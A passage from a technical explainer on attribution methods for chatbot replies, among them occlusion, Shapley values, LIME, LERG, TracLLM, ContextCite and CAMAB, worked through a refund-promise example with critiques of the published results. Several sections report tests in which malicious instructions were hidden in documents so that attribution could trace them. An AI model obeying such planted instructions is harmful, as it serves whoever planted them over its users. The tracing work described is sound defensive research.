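Occlusion satisfies all of these except efficiency, which is the main reason to prefer Shapley values for dividing the credit. But the shares are easy to misread. The illness has a Shapley value of 0.425, yet leaving it out of the full message lowers the promise rate by 0.80, and mentioning it alone raises the rate only from 0.05 to 0.10. A reader who added the illness's score to the starting probability would expect a rate of 0.475 for a customer who mentions only the illness. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier tests in which scores from SHAP, a popular family of Shapley-based methods,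 predicted a model's outputs on masked inputs worse than a constant would.

### When two turns state the same fact

Suppose instead that the airline cancelled the flight. The customer says so in the first message and again two turns later, and either mention is enough for a refund. The probability of the promise is 0.05 with neither mention and 0.90 with one or both.

Occlusion now gives each mention a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other in place. An investigator who relied on occlusion would conclude that the cancellation had nothing to do with the refund. The Shapley value of each mention is 0.425, because the first mention added contributes 0.85, the second contributes nothing, and each comes first in half of the orderings.

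However, the illness and the insurance also got 0.425, and there the bot rarely made the promise unless it had both facts. Shapley values cannot distinguish these situations, so it helps to report them alongside occlusion scores and a third score, the rise in *v* when only that unit is kept.

| Pair of units | Rise when kept alone | Occlusion | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness and insurance (both needed) | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.425 |
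| Two mentions of the cancellation (either enough) | 0.85 | 0 | 0.425 |

Customers restate their problem, and bots often summarize it back to them. An occlusion score of zero therefore needs a second check, in which the investigator removes every statement of the same fact at once.

Researchers have also developed scores for interactions between units. *SPEX* (2025) presents a method that searches long inputs for these interactions. In one 128-sentence text, the three-way interaction it ranked highest consisted of three sentences that people had labelled as relevant. Butler and colleagues report that SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for an input of 100 units and that their own method needs about a tenth as many.

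### Sampling the orders

An exact Shapley calculation requires *v* for all 2ⁿ sets of units, which for ten units is 1,024 values, compared with 11 for occlusion. Researchers therefore usually estimate Shapley values by Monte Carlo sampling, in which they draw some orders at random and average over them. For 20 sentences, each order requires at most 19 new values once *v* is known for the empty and the full conversation, so 100 orders require at most 1,902 values, including those two.

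The estimates can be rough. In the refund example, the illness adds 0.05 if it comes before the insurance and 0.80 if it comes after. The average over five random orders has a standard error of 0.17, and reducing this to 0.05 takes 57 orders. If the illness comes after the insurance in four of the five orders, it scores 0.65 and the insurance scores 0.20. Three in eight samples of five orders are at least this lopsided, in one direction or the other. The scores still add up to exactly 0.85, because the contributions in every order add up to the same total, so a correct sum doesn't show that the individual scores are right.

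With text-only access and a modest 20 replies per value, the 1,902 values come to 38,040 replies.

Shapley values also depend more than occlusion on off-distribution inputs. Every order of adding the parts starts with a nearly empty conversation, such as one where the customer says only "Yes. I'm also a gold member." A score can therefore partly reflect how the model handles fragments that no customer would send.

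### LERG: which words of the message affect which words of the reply

*Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation* (Tuan, Pryor and colleagues, 2021) adapts these ideas to dialogue. Its method, LERG, produces a matrix with a row for each token of the message and a column for each token of the reply. The entry Φᵢⱼ measures how much message token *i* affects reply token *j*, which a single score per message token could not show. In one of the paper's examples, LERG links "thanks" in the reply to "would like" in the message, and "No" to the question mark.

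LERG keeps the reply fixed and looks up the probability of each of its tokens after altered versions of the message. Simple differences in probability would favour tokens that were likely to begin with. If an alteration halves the probability of one token from 0.90 to 0.45 and of another from 0.02 to 0.01, the differences are 0.45 and 0.01, although the proportional effect is the same. Tuan and colleagues therefore measure relative change, in two variants of the method. For an altered message *x*′, LERG_L uses the ratio

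*P*(*y*ⱼ | *x*′, *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁) / *P*(*y*ⱼ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁)

and fits a linear model that predicts this ratio from which message tokens remain, much as the surrogate method LIME does. LERG_S follows the Shapley value more closely. It samples altered messages that lack token *i* and averages the effect of putting the token back:

Φᵢⱼ = average of [ log *P*(*y*ⱼ | *x*′ with *i*, *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁) − log *P*(*y*ⱼ | *x*′, *y*₁ … *y*ⱼ₋₁) ]

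Both variants take the earlier reply tokens as given, which affects where the influence appears. After "you will get a full", the word "refund" is nearly certain whatever the customer wrote, so the numbers in its column will be small. The customer's words will mostly appear to affect earlier tokens, where the reply could still have been different.

Tuan and colleagues claim three properties for LERG. Unbiased approximation means that the entries add up to roughly log *P*(*y* | *x*) − log *P*(*y*), the total effect of the message on the reply. Consistency means that if a message token always changes one reply token more than another, its score is higher for the reply token it changes more. Cause identification means that if one message token always raises a reply token's probability more than another message token does, the first message token scores higher for that reply token. They say ordinary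 Shapley values have the last two properties, and LIME has only cause identification.

The claim of unbiased approximation is the weakest. Its proof uses the log-difference formula, so it covers only LERG_S. In the experiments, Tuan and colleagues also changed at most half of each message to avoid unnatural inputs. This is sensible, but the samples then never come near the empty message that the total is supposed to be measured against. With the three units of the refund example, this limit would allow only one removal at a time, and LERG_S would become occlusion on a logarithmic scale. The illness and the insurance would score about 2.20 each and 4.39 together, while the total effect is log(0.90/0.05) = 2.89.

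#### The DailyDialog experiments

Tuan and colleagues further trained two small models on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. One was based on GPT, an early OpenAI language model, and the other was DialoGPT, a version built for dialogue. Their test perplexities were 12.35 and 11.83. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a value of 12 is roughly like choosing among 12 equally likely tokens at each step. Each explanation method that relied on altered messages could use 1,000 of them.

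In the removal test, Tuan and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring message tokens and measured how much the perplexity of the reply rose. LERG_S did 12.8% better than a Shapley variant without the usual weights, and LERG_L did 2.2% better than LIME. In the retention test, they kept only the highest-scoring tokens, and the advantages were 5.1% and 3.4%. The tokens chosen by LERG_S gave a lower perplexity than the full message. They infer that LERG_S finds the relevant words and leaves out those that make the model less certain. Results were similar on a second set of conversations and on news summaries.

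Part of this advantage may come from the choice of measure. LERG_S ranks tokens by their effect on log-probabilities, from which perplexity is calculated, while the Shapley variant ranks them by their effect on probabilities. A test that measured changes in probability might have favoured the Shapley variant.

The user study involved 200 conversations. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw only the top 20% of a message's tokens and chose the right reply from four options. For example, a worker who saw "roses cost" should choose "They are only $20 a dozen." Three workers answered for each conversation and method.

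| Tokens shown | Correct choices (%) | Average confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| LERG_S | 56.03 | 3.35 |
| Shapley without weights | 53.65 | 3.20 |
| LERG_L | 47.97 | 3.24 |
| LIME | 46.37 | 3.26 |
| Gradients | 42.52 | 2.97 |
| Random | 36.15 | 3.00 |
| Attention weights | 34.75 | 2.81 |

Guessing would give 25%, so even random tokens helped. LERG_S clearly beat random tokens, but its lead over the unweighted Shapley variant is only 2.4 percentage points. With 600 answers per method, the standard error of that difference is about 2.9 points if the answers are independent. The paper calls the difference significant, but these numbers don't support that. The study also measures how informative the tokens are to people, which is different from faithfulness.

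LERG has two limits that matter more for present-day systems. It needs scoring access, which outsiders rarely have for the strongest commercial models, and in these experiments it explained the probability of a human-written reply rather than the model's own. Tuan and colleagues chose the human reply because errors build up when a model samples token by token. In the refund case, this would show which of the customer's words made a human agent's answer more likely under the model. An investigator could apply the same formulas to the bot's own reply, but the published results do not cover that use.

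### What random replies do to the guarantees

Rauba and colleagues object that Shapley values have no well-founded theory for open-ended text generation. This objection is weaker when *v* is the probability that a reply promises a refund, because each set of units then has one true value and the axioms apply. But the investigator can only estimate those values. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examine which guarantees remain when the values are estimates.

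Efficiency fails if the program collects new replies each time a value appears in the formula. In the order A, B, C, the illness adds *v*(A) − *v*(∅) and the insurance adds *v*(A, B) − *v*(A). The two *v*(A) terms cancel only if both use the same estimate. If the first estimate is 0.10 and the second is 0.15, the contributions add up to 0.80 instead of 0.85.

Naudot and colleagues prove that symmetry and the null-player property still hold if the measured values are equal, but random estimates rarely are. In the refund example, the gold membership has no effect, yet with 20 replies per set its Shapley score has a standard error of about 0.045, so a score of 0.04 or −0.05 would be unsurprising.

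Caching restores the guarantees for the measured values. The program computes *v* once for each set and reuses the stored value, so the terms cancel. This also reduces the number of evaluations from *n* × 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ, or from 10,240 to 1,024 for ten units. But the stored values may be unrepresentative. If the program collects only one reply per set, there is a 10% chance that the full conversation doesn't produce the promise. The empty one usually doesn't either, so the scores would then add up to zero and still satisfy the efficiency axiom. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a system look less random than it is.

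Averaging many replies brings each value closer to the true probability, but the terms still don't cancel exactly if the program computes a new average for every use. It therefore makes sense to collect many replies for each set once and reuse their average. A second study would still produce somewhat different scores, so the investigator should report their standard errors.

Naudot and colleagues also consider a method that needs less computation. It calculates Shapley values within a sliding window of neighbouring units and keeps everything outside the window. With 20 units and a window of three, it needs at most 144 values. In the refund example, a window of two gives the illness a score of 0.425, the insurance 0.61 and the membership 0, which adds up to 1.04. The illness and the insurance have identical effects, but the insurance scores higher because it is in the middle and falls into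 both windows. If two facts that depend on each other are too far apart to share a window, the method treats each of them much as occlusion would.

In their experiment, GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, had to name a disease from a list of four to ten symptoms. Cached Shapley values agreed most consistently with the uncached ones, occlusion's agreement fluctuated, and a window of three fell in between. The uncached values are themselves random, so this comparison measures agreement with a noisy target. All the prompts were single questions, so the results provide little evidence about dialogue.

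### TokenSHAP

*TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) presents a method that needs only text. It compares each new reply with the reply to the full prompt, using TF-IDF vectors, which count words and give rare ones more weight. The comparison therefore depends more on wording than on meaning.

The program removes each token in turn and also tries a random sample of other combinations. A token's score is the average similarity of the replies when the token was present, minus the average when it was absent. Despite the name, this differs from the Shapley formula because it doesn't weight the sets by their size. If the program tries every combination, the score is the related Banzhaf value. The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree in the refund example, where only two units have any effect. But if three facts are all needed to raise *v* from 0 to 1, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf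 value of 1/4.

With few samples, the scores can be very inaccurate. Suppose the program removes only one unit at a time, and we use the probabilities in the refund table as the similarities. The average is 0.10 when the membership is present, because those sets lack either the illness or the insurance, and 0.90 when it is absent. The membership therefore scores −0.80 before the final rescaling, although it has no effect. The ranking is still the same as for occlusion, but the sign of the score is meaningless.

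Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested whether the method gives low scores to random words inserted into prompts. The original words scored 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. The gap was 0.019 when a language model judged the importance of the words and 0.017 when the scores were random. Random scores should show no gap in the long run, so 0.017 suggests how large the noise is, and the method's gap is only modestly larger. In a separate test, removing random combinations of tokens began to work better than removing single tokens once the program sampled about 40% of all combinations. For 20 tokens, that would be more than 400,000 combinations. Horovicz and Goldshmidt leave conversations with several turns to future work.

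### Searching long inputs

Some inputs are far too long for any of this, such as a conversation whose system prompt brings in hundreds of retrieved passages. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, reduce the work by searching for the few passages that matter most instead of scoring them all. To find the top *K* passages, their program:

1. splits the input in half repeatedly until there are more than *K* groups;
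2. computes a score for each group, for example its Shapley value;
3. keeps the *K* best groups and discards the rest;
4. splits each remaining group in half and repeats the scoring until every group is a single passage.

With *e* random orders, ordinary Shapley sampling needs on the order of *e* × *n* queries, while the search needs on the order of *K* × *e* × log *n*. For 200 passages, 20 orders and *K* = 5, that is 4,000 queries for ordinary sampling and at most 1,160 for the search.

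Wang and colleagues tested the method on documents in which they had hidden malicious instructions, so they knew which passages had caused the output. In one test, they inserted the same instruction five times into stories averaging 18,409 words and split the resulting text into 100-word passages. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each method selected five passages, and precision is the share of these that contained the instruction.

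| Method | Precision | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.21 | 464 |
| Each passage kept alone | 0.95 | 5 |
| Shapley, 5 orders | 0.71 | 1,043 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.93 | 4,280 |
| TracLLM | 0.96 | 645 |

Occlusion failed, as it did with the repeated cancellation, because four other copies remained after each removal. Keeping one passage at a time worked almost perfectly because each copy was enough by itself, and it took five seconds.

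The result was different when two passages caused the output only together. One stated that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea", and the other told the model to answer with Bob's favourite phrase. Keeping only one passage at a time found just 14% of the malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%. Wang and colleagues treated the model, GPT-4o mini, as a black box and replaced probabilities with a measure of word overlap between replies, so the search can also work with access only to the model's text.

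By default, TracLLM modifies Shapley values by averaging only the highest 20% of a group's contributions. It then takes the maximum of this score, the occlusion score and the score for the group alone. This helps it detect influential passages, but the scores no longer divide the credit among them. In the refund example, the illness and the insurance would each score at least 0.80, as they do with occlusion. When the values are noisy, selecting the highest contributions also inflates the scores, so a passage with no effect would tend to score above zero. Wang and colleagues largely avoided this in their tests by having the models always choose the most likely token, which outsiders often cannot do with commercial systems.

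The search can also discard a group too early if one passage in the group favours the reply and another works against it. And it saves no queries on short inputs. For a conversation of 20 sentences, with the same settings as before, it could take up to 540 queries, while ordinary Shapley sampling would take 400.

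## Local surrogates fitted around one reply

Occlusion and Shapley methods calculate each unit's score from a fixed formula. An investigator can also fit a local surrogate, a simple model that predicts how the system will respond to variants of one conversation, and use its coefficients as the scores. Comparing the surrogate's predictions with the system's actual responses shows how much the explanation leaves out.

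### LIME step by step

The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin presented in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They designed it for classifiers. To explain one output, the program:

1. creates variants of the input by removing random sets of units, and records in a mask of ones and zeros which units remain;
2. sends every variant to the system and records the probability of the output under study;
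3. gives each variant a weight, which is larger the closer the variant is to the original;
4. chooses a small number *K* of units that predict the probabilities well, and fits a linear model to them;
5. reports the coefficients of that model as the units' scores.

If *f* is the system, *z* a variant, *z*′ its mask and *g* the surrogate, LIME looks for the *g* that minimizes

Σ π(*z*) × [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′)]² + Ω(*g*), with π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / (2σ²))

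The sum is the weighted squared error over all variants. *D* is the distance between the variant and the original input *x*, and σ is the kernel width, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The factor of 2 is in LIME's software for text but not in the original paper. Ω penalizes complexity, and for text it rules out surrogates with more than *K* words. The software selects the *K* words with Lasso, a type of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero.

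Ribeiro and colleagues show what such scores can reveal, using a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of posts it had not seen in training. LIME attributed one of the classifier's predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those examples belonged to "Atheism".

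Many task-oriented chatbots contain a similar classifier, which assigns each message to an intent such as "flight" or "meal". LIME suits this component well because the classifier outputs a probability for each label. In *Towards Explainable Dialogue Systems*, Joshi, Chatterjee and Ekbal (2021) studied an intent classifier for airline questions, using a method that needs the model's parameters. The classifier mislabelled four of the six "meal" questions in the test set, and they attribute this to the city names in those questions, which pointed to "flight". The two questions it labelled correctly named no cities. Six questions are very few, but someone without access to the parameters could check this explanation by removing the city names and seeing whether the label changes.

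To apply LIME to a chatbot that writes free text, the investigator replaces the classifier's probability with *v*(*S*). The rest of the procedure stays the same.

### How the settings change the coefficients

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, worked out the coefficients LIME produces when the number of variants is very large. Their formulas show how much these coefficients depend on choices unrelated to the system under study.

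LIME's scores can depend on the kernel width, which sets how quickly a variant's weight falls as words are removed. In the text version, the weight depends only on the share of distinct words removed. At the default width of 0.25, a variant missing half of them has a weight of 0.50, and one missing 90% has a weight of 0.02. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, so an investigator should try several and distrust any score that changes sign.

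The surrogate's coefficients also depend on how the masks are distributed. For each variant, LIME first chooses the number of words to remove uniformly at random, from one to all of them. In the refund example, this gives the gold membership a negative coefficient, although the membership has no effect. The table shows the coefficients for different masks and weights, assuming that the investigator knows the true probabilities and that the surrogate includes all three units.

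| Masks and weights | Illness | Insurance | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation and single removals | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| LIME's masks, default width | 0.490 | 0.490 | −0.131 |
| LIME's masks, equal weights | 0.300 | 0.300 | −0.125 |
| All eight sets, equal weights | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0 |

The negative score arises because LIME's random masks always remove at least one unit. When a variant lacks just one unit, the bot usually promises the refund only if that unit is the membership, so the membership appears to make the promise less likely. The error shrinks as the text gets longer. With 17 more sentences that have no effect, LIME's masks with equal weights would give the membership a score of −0.002 and the other two facts 0.42 each.

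LIME's text version removes every occurrence of a word at once. This helps if a customer writes "cancelled" in two turns, but not if they write "called off" in the second.

The third setting is the number of variants, 5,000 by default. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values as this number grows. The number of variants their theorem requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, and at the default width it also contains a factor of more than 10⁶⁹. In practice, far fewer variants are enough. With 5,000 variants of a review containing 35 distinct words, the coefficients closely matched the values that the theory predicts.

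Running 5,000 variants takes seconds with a classifier on a laptop, but with a commercial chatbot it requires 5,000 paid requests, or 100,000 with 20 replies per variant. An investigator with text-only access can avoid most of this cost by drawing a new mask for each request and collecting only one reply, because the regression averages out the randomness across masks. If each of the three units in the refund example has a 50% chance of being kept, 200 replies give each coefficient a standard error of about 0.05.

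With so few replies, chance still affects the scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME. Repeating the whole procedure with new masks shows how much the scores vary.

### What a linear surrogate misses

With all eight sets weighted equally, the best linear surrogate for the refund example is

−0.1375 + 0.425*A* + 0.425*B*

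where *A* and *B* are 1 if the illness or the insurance is present and 0 otherwise. The coefficients equal the Shapley values calculated earlier, and R², the share of the variation in *v* that the surrogate accounts for, is 0.72.

| Facts present | Actual probability | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | −0.14 |
| One | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.71 |

An R² of 0.72 may sound respectable, but the surrogate predicts that a customer with only one of the facts would get the promise 29% of the time, nearly three times the true rate. It also predicts a negative probability for a customer with neither. Most importantly, it gives no sign that the bot rarely makes the promise without both facts. One more term corrects all of this:

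*v* = 0.05 + 0.05*A* + 0.05*B* + 0.75*AB*

The product *AB* is 1 only when both facts are present, and the formula matches every row of the refund table.

An interaction term also distinguishes the two cases that Shapley values could not. When the customer mentions the cancelled flight twice and either mention is enough, the linear coefficients are again 0.425 each, but the exact formula is 0.05 + 0.85*A* + 0.85*B* − 0.85*AB*. A positive interaction means that the units have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means that they partly replace each other.

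Mardaoui and Garreau examine the same problem for rules that require several words at once. They show that LIME gives large positive coefficients to the words in the rule and small ones to all others, which they call a satisfying property. But in a long text with equal weights, each word's coefficient is about 0.5 if the rule needs two words and about 0.3 if it needs three. A reader who sees 0.5 can't tell whether the word raises the probability by 0.5 on its own or has no effect without the other word.

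Randomness in the replies lowers R² when the investigator has collected only one yes-or-no reply for each mask. In the refund example, the linear surrogate would reach only about 0.44, and even the exact formula would reach only 0.61. The investigator should therefore compare a surrogate's fit with the best fit possible given this randomness, which requires repeated replies for at least some masks.

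### Explaining each word of the output

LIME explains a single output number. *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2017) presents an early extension to text outputs. Its method, SOCRAT, works with text-only access and links groups of input tokens to groups of output tokens in three stages.

First, a variational autoencoder generates variants of the input sentence. This neural network turns a sentence into a range of nearby points in a numerical space and turns points back into sentences. Points close to the original should produce sentences with a similar meaning. For "Students said they looked forward to his class", the variants included "Students said they looked forward to his meal", but also "What having they: visit to his language?" Variants like the second are off-distribution inputs, and a system's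 response to them may be weak evidence of how it handles real sentences.

Next, SOCRAT fits a separate Bayesian logistic regression for every token *y*ⱼ of the original output:

P(*y*ⱼ appears in the new output) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ θᵢⱼ*z*ᵢ))

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if input token *i* is still in the variant, and θᵢⱼ measures how strongly that token is associated with *y*ⱼ. The Bayesian version also gives an uncertainty range for each θᵢⱼ, which is wide for tokens that are kept in few variants or in nearly all of them.

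The resulting graph links every input token to every output token, which makes it too dense to read. In the last stage, SOCRAT therefore divides the graph into groups so that the links it cuts are as weak as possible, taking the uncertainty ranges into account.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested SOCRAT on a black box whose correct explanation they knew, a dictionary that maps about 130,000 English words to their pronunciations. They labelled by hand which letters produce which sounds in 100 words. SOCRAT's alignment error rate was about ten percentage points higher than that of a specialized alignment program trained on the whole dictionary. This tests faithfulness, but only for the regression and grouping. It did not involve the autoencoder, because the variants were dictionary words that differed from the original by at most two letter changes.

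The translation tests did use the autoencoder. In the strongest one, which used 50 variants, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately introduced a flaw. They added "However" to the English side of about 6,000 sentence pairs with informal French, and trained a translation model on these and a million ordinary pairs. When the model translated "However, you might think this is good" with the informal "tu", SOCRAT linked "However" strongly to "tu". Removing "However" made the model switch to the formal register, which confirmed the explanation. They also found that Microsoft's Azure translator rendered "doctor" as masculine and "charming" dancers as feminine in French. SOCRAT linked these words to the gendered forms, but they had no planted cause to check those explanations against.

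Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's dialogue test was much smaller. They trained a deliberately mediocre chatbot on about 14 million two-line film exchanges. It answered "What do you mean it doesn't matter?" with "I don't know", as if it had understood the question. Using 50 variants of the question, SOCRAT found that few words other than "What" and "you" had much influence on the reply. The model's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each input word, showed a similar pattern. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola infer that the model had probably memorized a connection between question words and stock answers. This is plausible, but it rests on one exchange, and attention weights are a weak check. In the LERG user study, attention weights helped people choose the right reply no more than random tokens did.

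SOCRAT records only whether the original output tokens reappear, which is a serious weakness in a case like the refund. It would treat "You will not get a full refund" as a perfect match for "You will get a full refund" because the refusal contains every word of the original reply.

### Longer conversations and fewer queries

Customers' conversations and the documents a bot retrieves can run to hundreds of sentences, so later work has focused on reducing the number of queries. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) keeps the linear surrogate but fits it differently. Each variant includes each sentence with probability 1/2, and all variants have equal weight. With scoring access, the method obtains the probability *p* of the original reply after each variant and converts it to the logit, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so that the surrogate can't predict a negative probability. It fits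 the surrogate with Lasso, which sets the coefficients of most sentences to zero.

The method can work with few variants because most statements depend on only a handful of sentences. If a statement depends on *k* of a text's *d* sentences, theory suggests that the number of variants needed grows in proportion to *k* × log *d*. In one example, 32 variants were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small models with published parameters. They measured how much the log-probability of the original statement fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of removing random sets of sentences. With 32 variants, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, attention weights, gradients and text similarity. Leave-one-out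 needs one request per sentence, and the Wikipedia articles in one dataset averaged 166 sentences.

ContextCite was also used to find malicious instructions hidden in documents. According to the paper's main text, the instruction received the highest score in more than 95% of cases. In the detailed results, it scored highest in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B, but in only 90% and 85% of cases in two sets of about 20 examples on Phi-3-mini. Hidden instructions are also a favourable test, because a single sentence usually has a very large effect on the reply.

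In the refund example, fitting logits raises R² from 0.72 to 0.80. The surrogate then predicts a promise rate of 0.78 with both facts and 0.22 with one. The prediction for one fact is still about twice the true rate of 0.10. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear surrogate to fail when many sentences contain the same information, as with the repeated cancellation. They recommend testing it on a few variants not used to fit it.

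ContextCite scores measure how much a sentence in the context causes a statement in the reply, not whether it supports the statement. If the bot's training would lead it to promise a refund even without the sentence in the booking terms that allows refunds, that sentence gets a low score, although it supports the promise. Like LERG, ContextCite also takes the earlier part of the reply as given. If the bot writes "You have insurance. You will get a full refund", the second sentence may follow mainly from the first, so the customer's own statement about insurance may score close to zero for the refund sentence.

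ContextCite is hard to use with text-only access. If none of 20 sampled replies contains the promise, the estimated probability is zero and its logit is minus infinity, so the investigator has to adjust the estimates or fit the surrogate to probabilities instead of logits.

MExGen, the framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues that scores sentences before phrases or words, works with access to either the output text alone or the full probabilities. Unlike LIME, its surrogate, C-LIME, limits the number of variants to a small multiple of the number of units and removes only a few units at once. With ten variants per unit, for example, 20 sentences need about 200 variants instead of thousands. Removing few units keeps the variants close to the original conversation and brings the scores closer to occlusion scores. The two are equal if the limit is one unit, so the limit must be at least two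 to detect a fact that the customer stated twice.

The table shows how much the output changed when Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-scoring parts of the input, up to 20% of its tokens. Higher numbers are better, but only those in the same row are comparable. L-SHAP is MExGen's version of Shapley values and considers only neighbouring units. PartitionSHAP is a standard method that scores clusters of tokens.

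| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Occlusion | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

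L-SHAP did better than C-LIME in the third row and tied with it in the first, although the paper reports that C-LIME consistently outperforms the other methods. C-LIME also uses several times as many queries as occlusion, but its lead over occlusion was small in three of the five rows. Plain occlusion may be good enough for a short conversation with no repeated facts.

In 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* applied MExGen to three newer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B. The task was again to answer short questions about a passage, and the study used the models' probabilities rather than their text alone.

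### Adding interactions

A surrogate with interaction terms can represent the refund rule exactly, but the number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of sentences. Twenty sentences form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and 1,000 sentences form 499,500 pairs, so testing each term separately is infeasible for long inputs.

*SPEX* gets around this by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It uses a Fourier decomposition, which expresses *v* as a sum of terms for single units, pairs, triples and so on. If *a* and *b* are +1 when the illness and the insurance are present and −1 when they are absent, the refund table becomes

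*v* = 0.2875 + 0.2125*a* + 0.2125*b* + 0.1875*ab*

Only four of the eight possible terms are nonzero. Each term's squared coefficient measures its contribution to the variation in *v*. The pair accounts for 28% of the total, which is the part the linear surrogate missed.

The program chooses its masks in advance, using techniques from channel coding, the mathematics of recovering a message from a noisy signal. It can then identify the large terms from the replies to these masks, without a separate test for each term. The paper reports that the method works with more than 1,000 units. On sentiment classification and two question-answering datasets, it matched the models' outputs better than the methods it was compared with.

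The method can fail if many small interactions matter. It also still needs many queries. Even ProxySPEX, a successor by Butler and colleagues that uses fewer queries, would require about 40,000 replies for an input of 100 units if an investigator with text-only access collected 20 replies for each mask.

It is also unclear how to check the interactions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that an evaluation of SPEX on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, compared its results with words that people had marked as relevant. Because these marks do not show which facts belong together, the comparison can show that SPEX found relevant words, but not that it identified the right combinations. The paper also notes that SPEX has been tested on only a handful of datasets.

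For a short conversation, an investigator can add interaction terms for a few plausible pairs of sentences to an ordinary regression. In the refund example, a regression on 200 single replies would estimate the interaction of 0.75 with a standard error of about 0.08. The investigator should name the pairs in advance, because searching all 190 pairs in a 20-sentence conversation would turn up some large estimates by chance.

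### Letting earlier replies choose the next query

All these methods choose their masks without looking at the replies. CAMAB, the method Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) present in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, uses each result to choose the next mask. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler wants to find the slot machines that pay best but has to pay for every try. In CAMAB, the sentences are the machines and each query is a try.

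CAMAB uses a linear surrogate with one coefficient per sentence and maintains a range of plausible values for each coefficient. In each round, it draws a value from each range and keeps the sentences whose values are positive. It then obtains the average log-probability of the original reply's tokens, given only those sentences, and updates the ranges. It therefore includes sentences that seem to help in most rounds and still tries uncertain ones occasionally.

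Pan and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 examples from each of three datasets. The table shows BERTScores between Llama-3.1-8B's original replies on HotpotQA and its replies after the three highest-scoring sentences were removed. Lower is better, because a lower score means the removal changed the reply more.

| Queries | CAMAB | SHAP | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.464 | 0.598 | 0.549 |
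| 40 | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.537 |
| 60 | 0.418 | 0.444 | 0.529 |

CAMAB's lead over SHAP was largest with 20 queries and mostly disappeared with 60. Its lead over ContextCite was larger with 40 and 60 queries than with 20. On news summaries, CAMAB was nearly tied with SHAP at 40 queries. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the search can settle on a poor solution and that the other methods may do better when many queries are available.

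ContextCite performed weakly here, but in its developers' tests it found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, a version of LIME whose weights produce Shapley values. Pan and colleagues suggest that Lasso needs more data than 40 queries provide. Another possible reason is that they fitted CAMAB and SHAP to average log-probabilities but ContextCite to logits, so the methods were not explaining quite the same quantity.

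In a separate test on 200 questions, people had marked CAMAB's top-scoring sentence as a supporting fact in 78% of cases, compared with 68% for SHAP and 5.5% for random scores. This is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, since a model can reach an answer without using the sentences people consider relevant.

Pan and colleagues describe CAMAB as suitable for black-box models, but it requires scoring access. They leave a text-only version to future work.

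They also claim that CAMAB captures interactions implicitly, through a matrix that tracks which sentences the program has kept together. However, the matrix updates do not use the reply's probability, which affects the matrix only by influencing which sentences the program keeps later. In the refund example, the matrix might record that the program often kept the illness and the insurance together, but the surrogate would still predict that each fact adds the same amount whether or not the other is present.

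## Stand-in models trained on many conversations

Occlusion, Shapley values and local surrogates all require new queries for each reply being explained. To explain 5,000 refund promises, the travel company has to send the bot a new set of altered conversations for each one. A stand-in model can be reused across many conversations. The investigator trains or chooses a second model that resembles the closed system, then studies that model without querying the closed one again. The investigator can also inspect the stand-in's parameters or read its rules.

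Some stand-ins only score how well a reply fits a prompt. Others are language models with published parameters, or models simple enough to read, such as decision trees or finite-state machines. An explanation of any of these stand-ins applies to the closed system only if both depend on the same parts of the conversation.

### A scorer of prompts and replies

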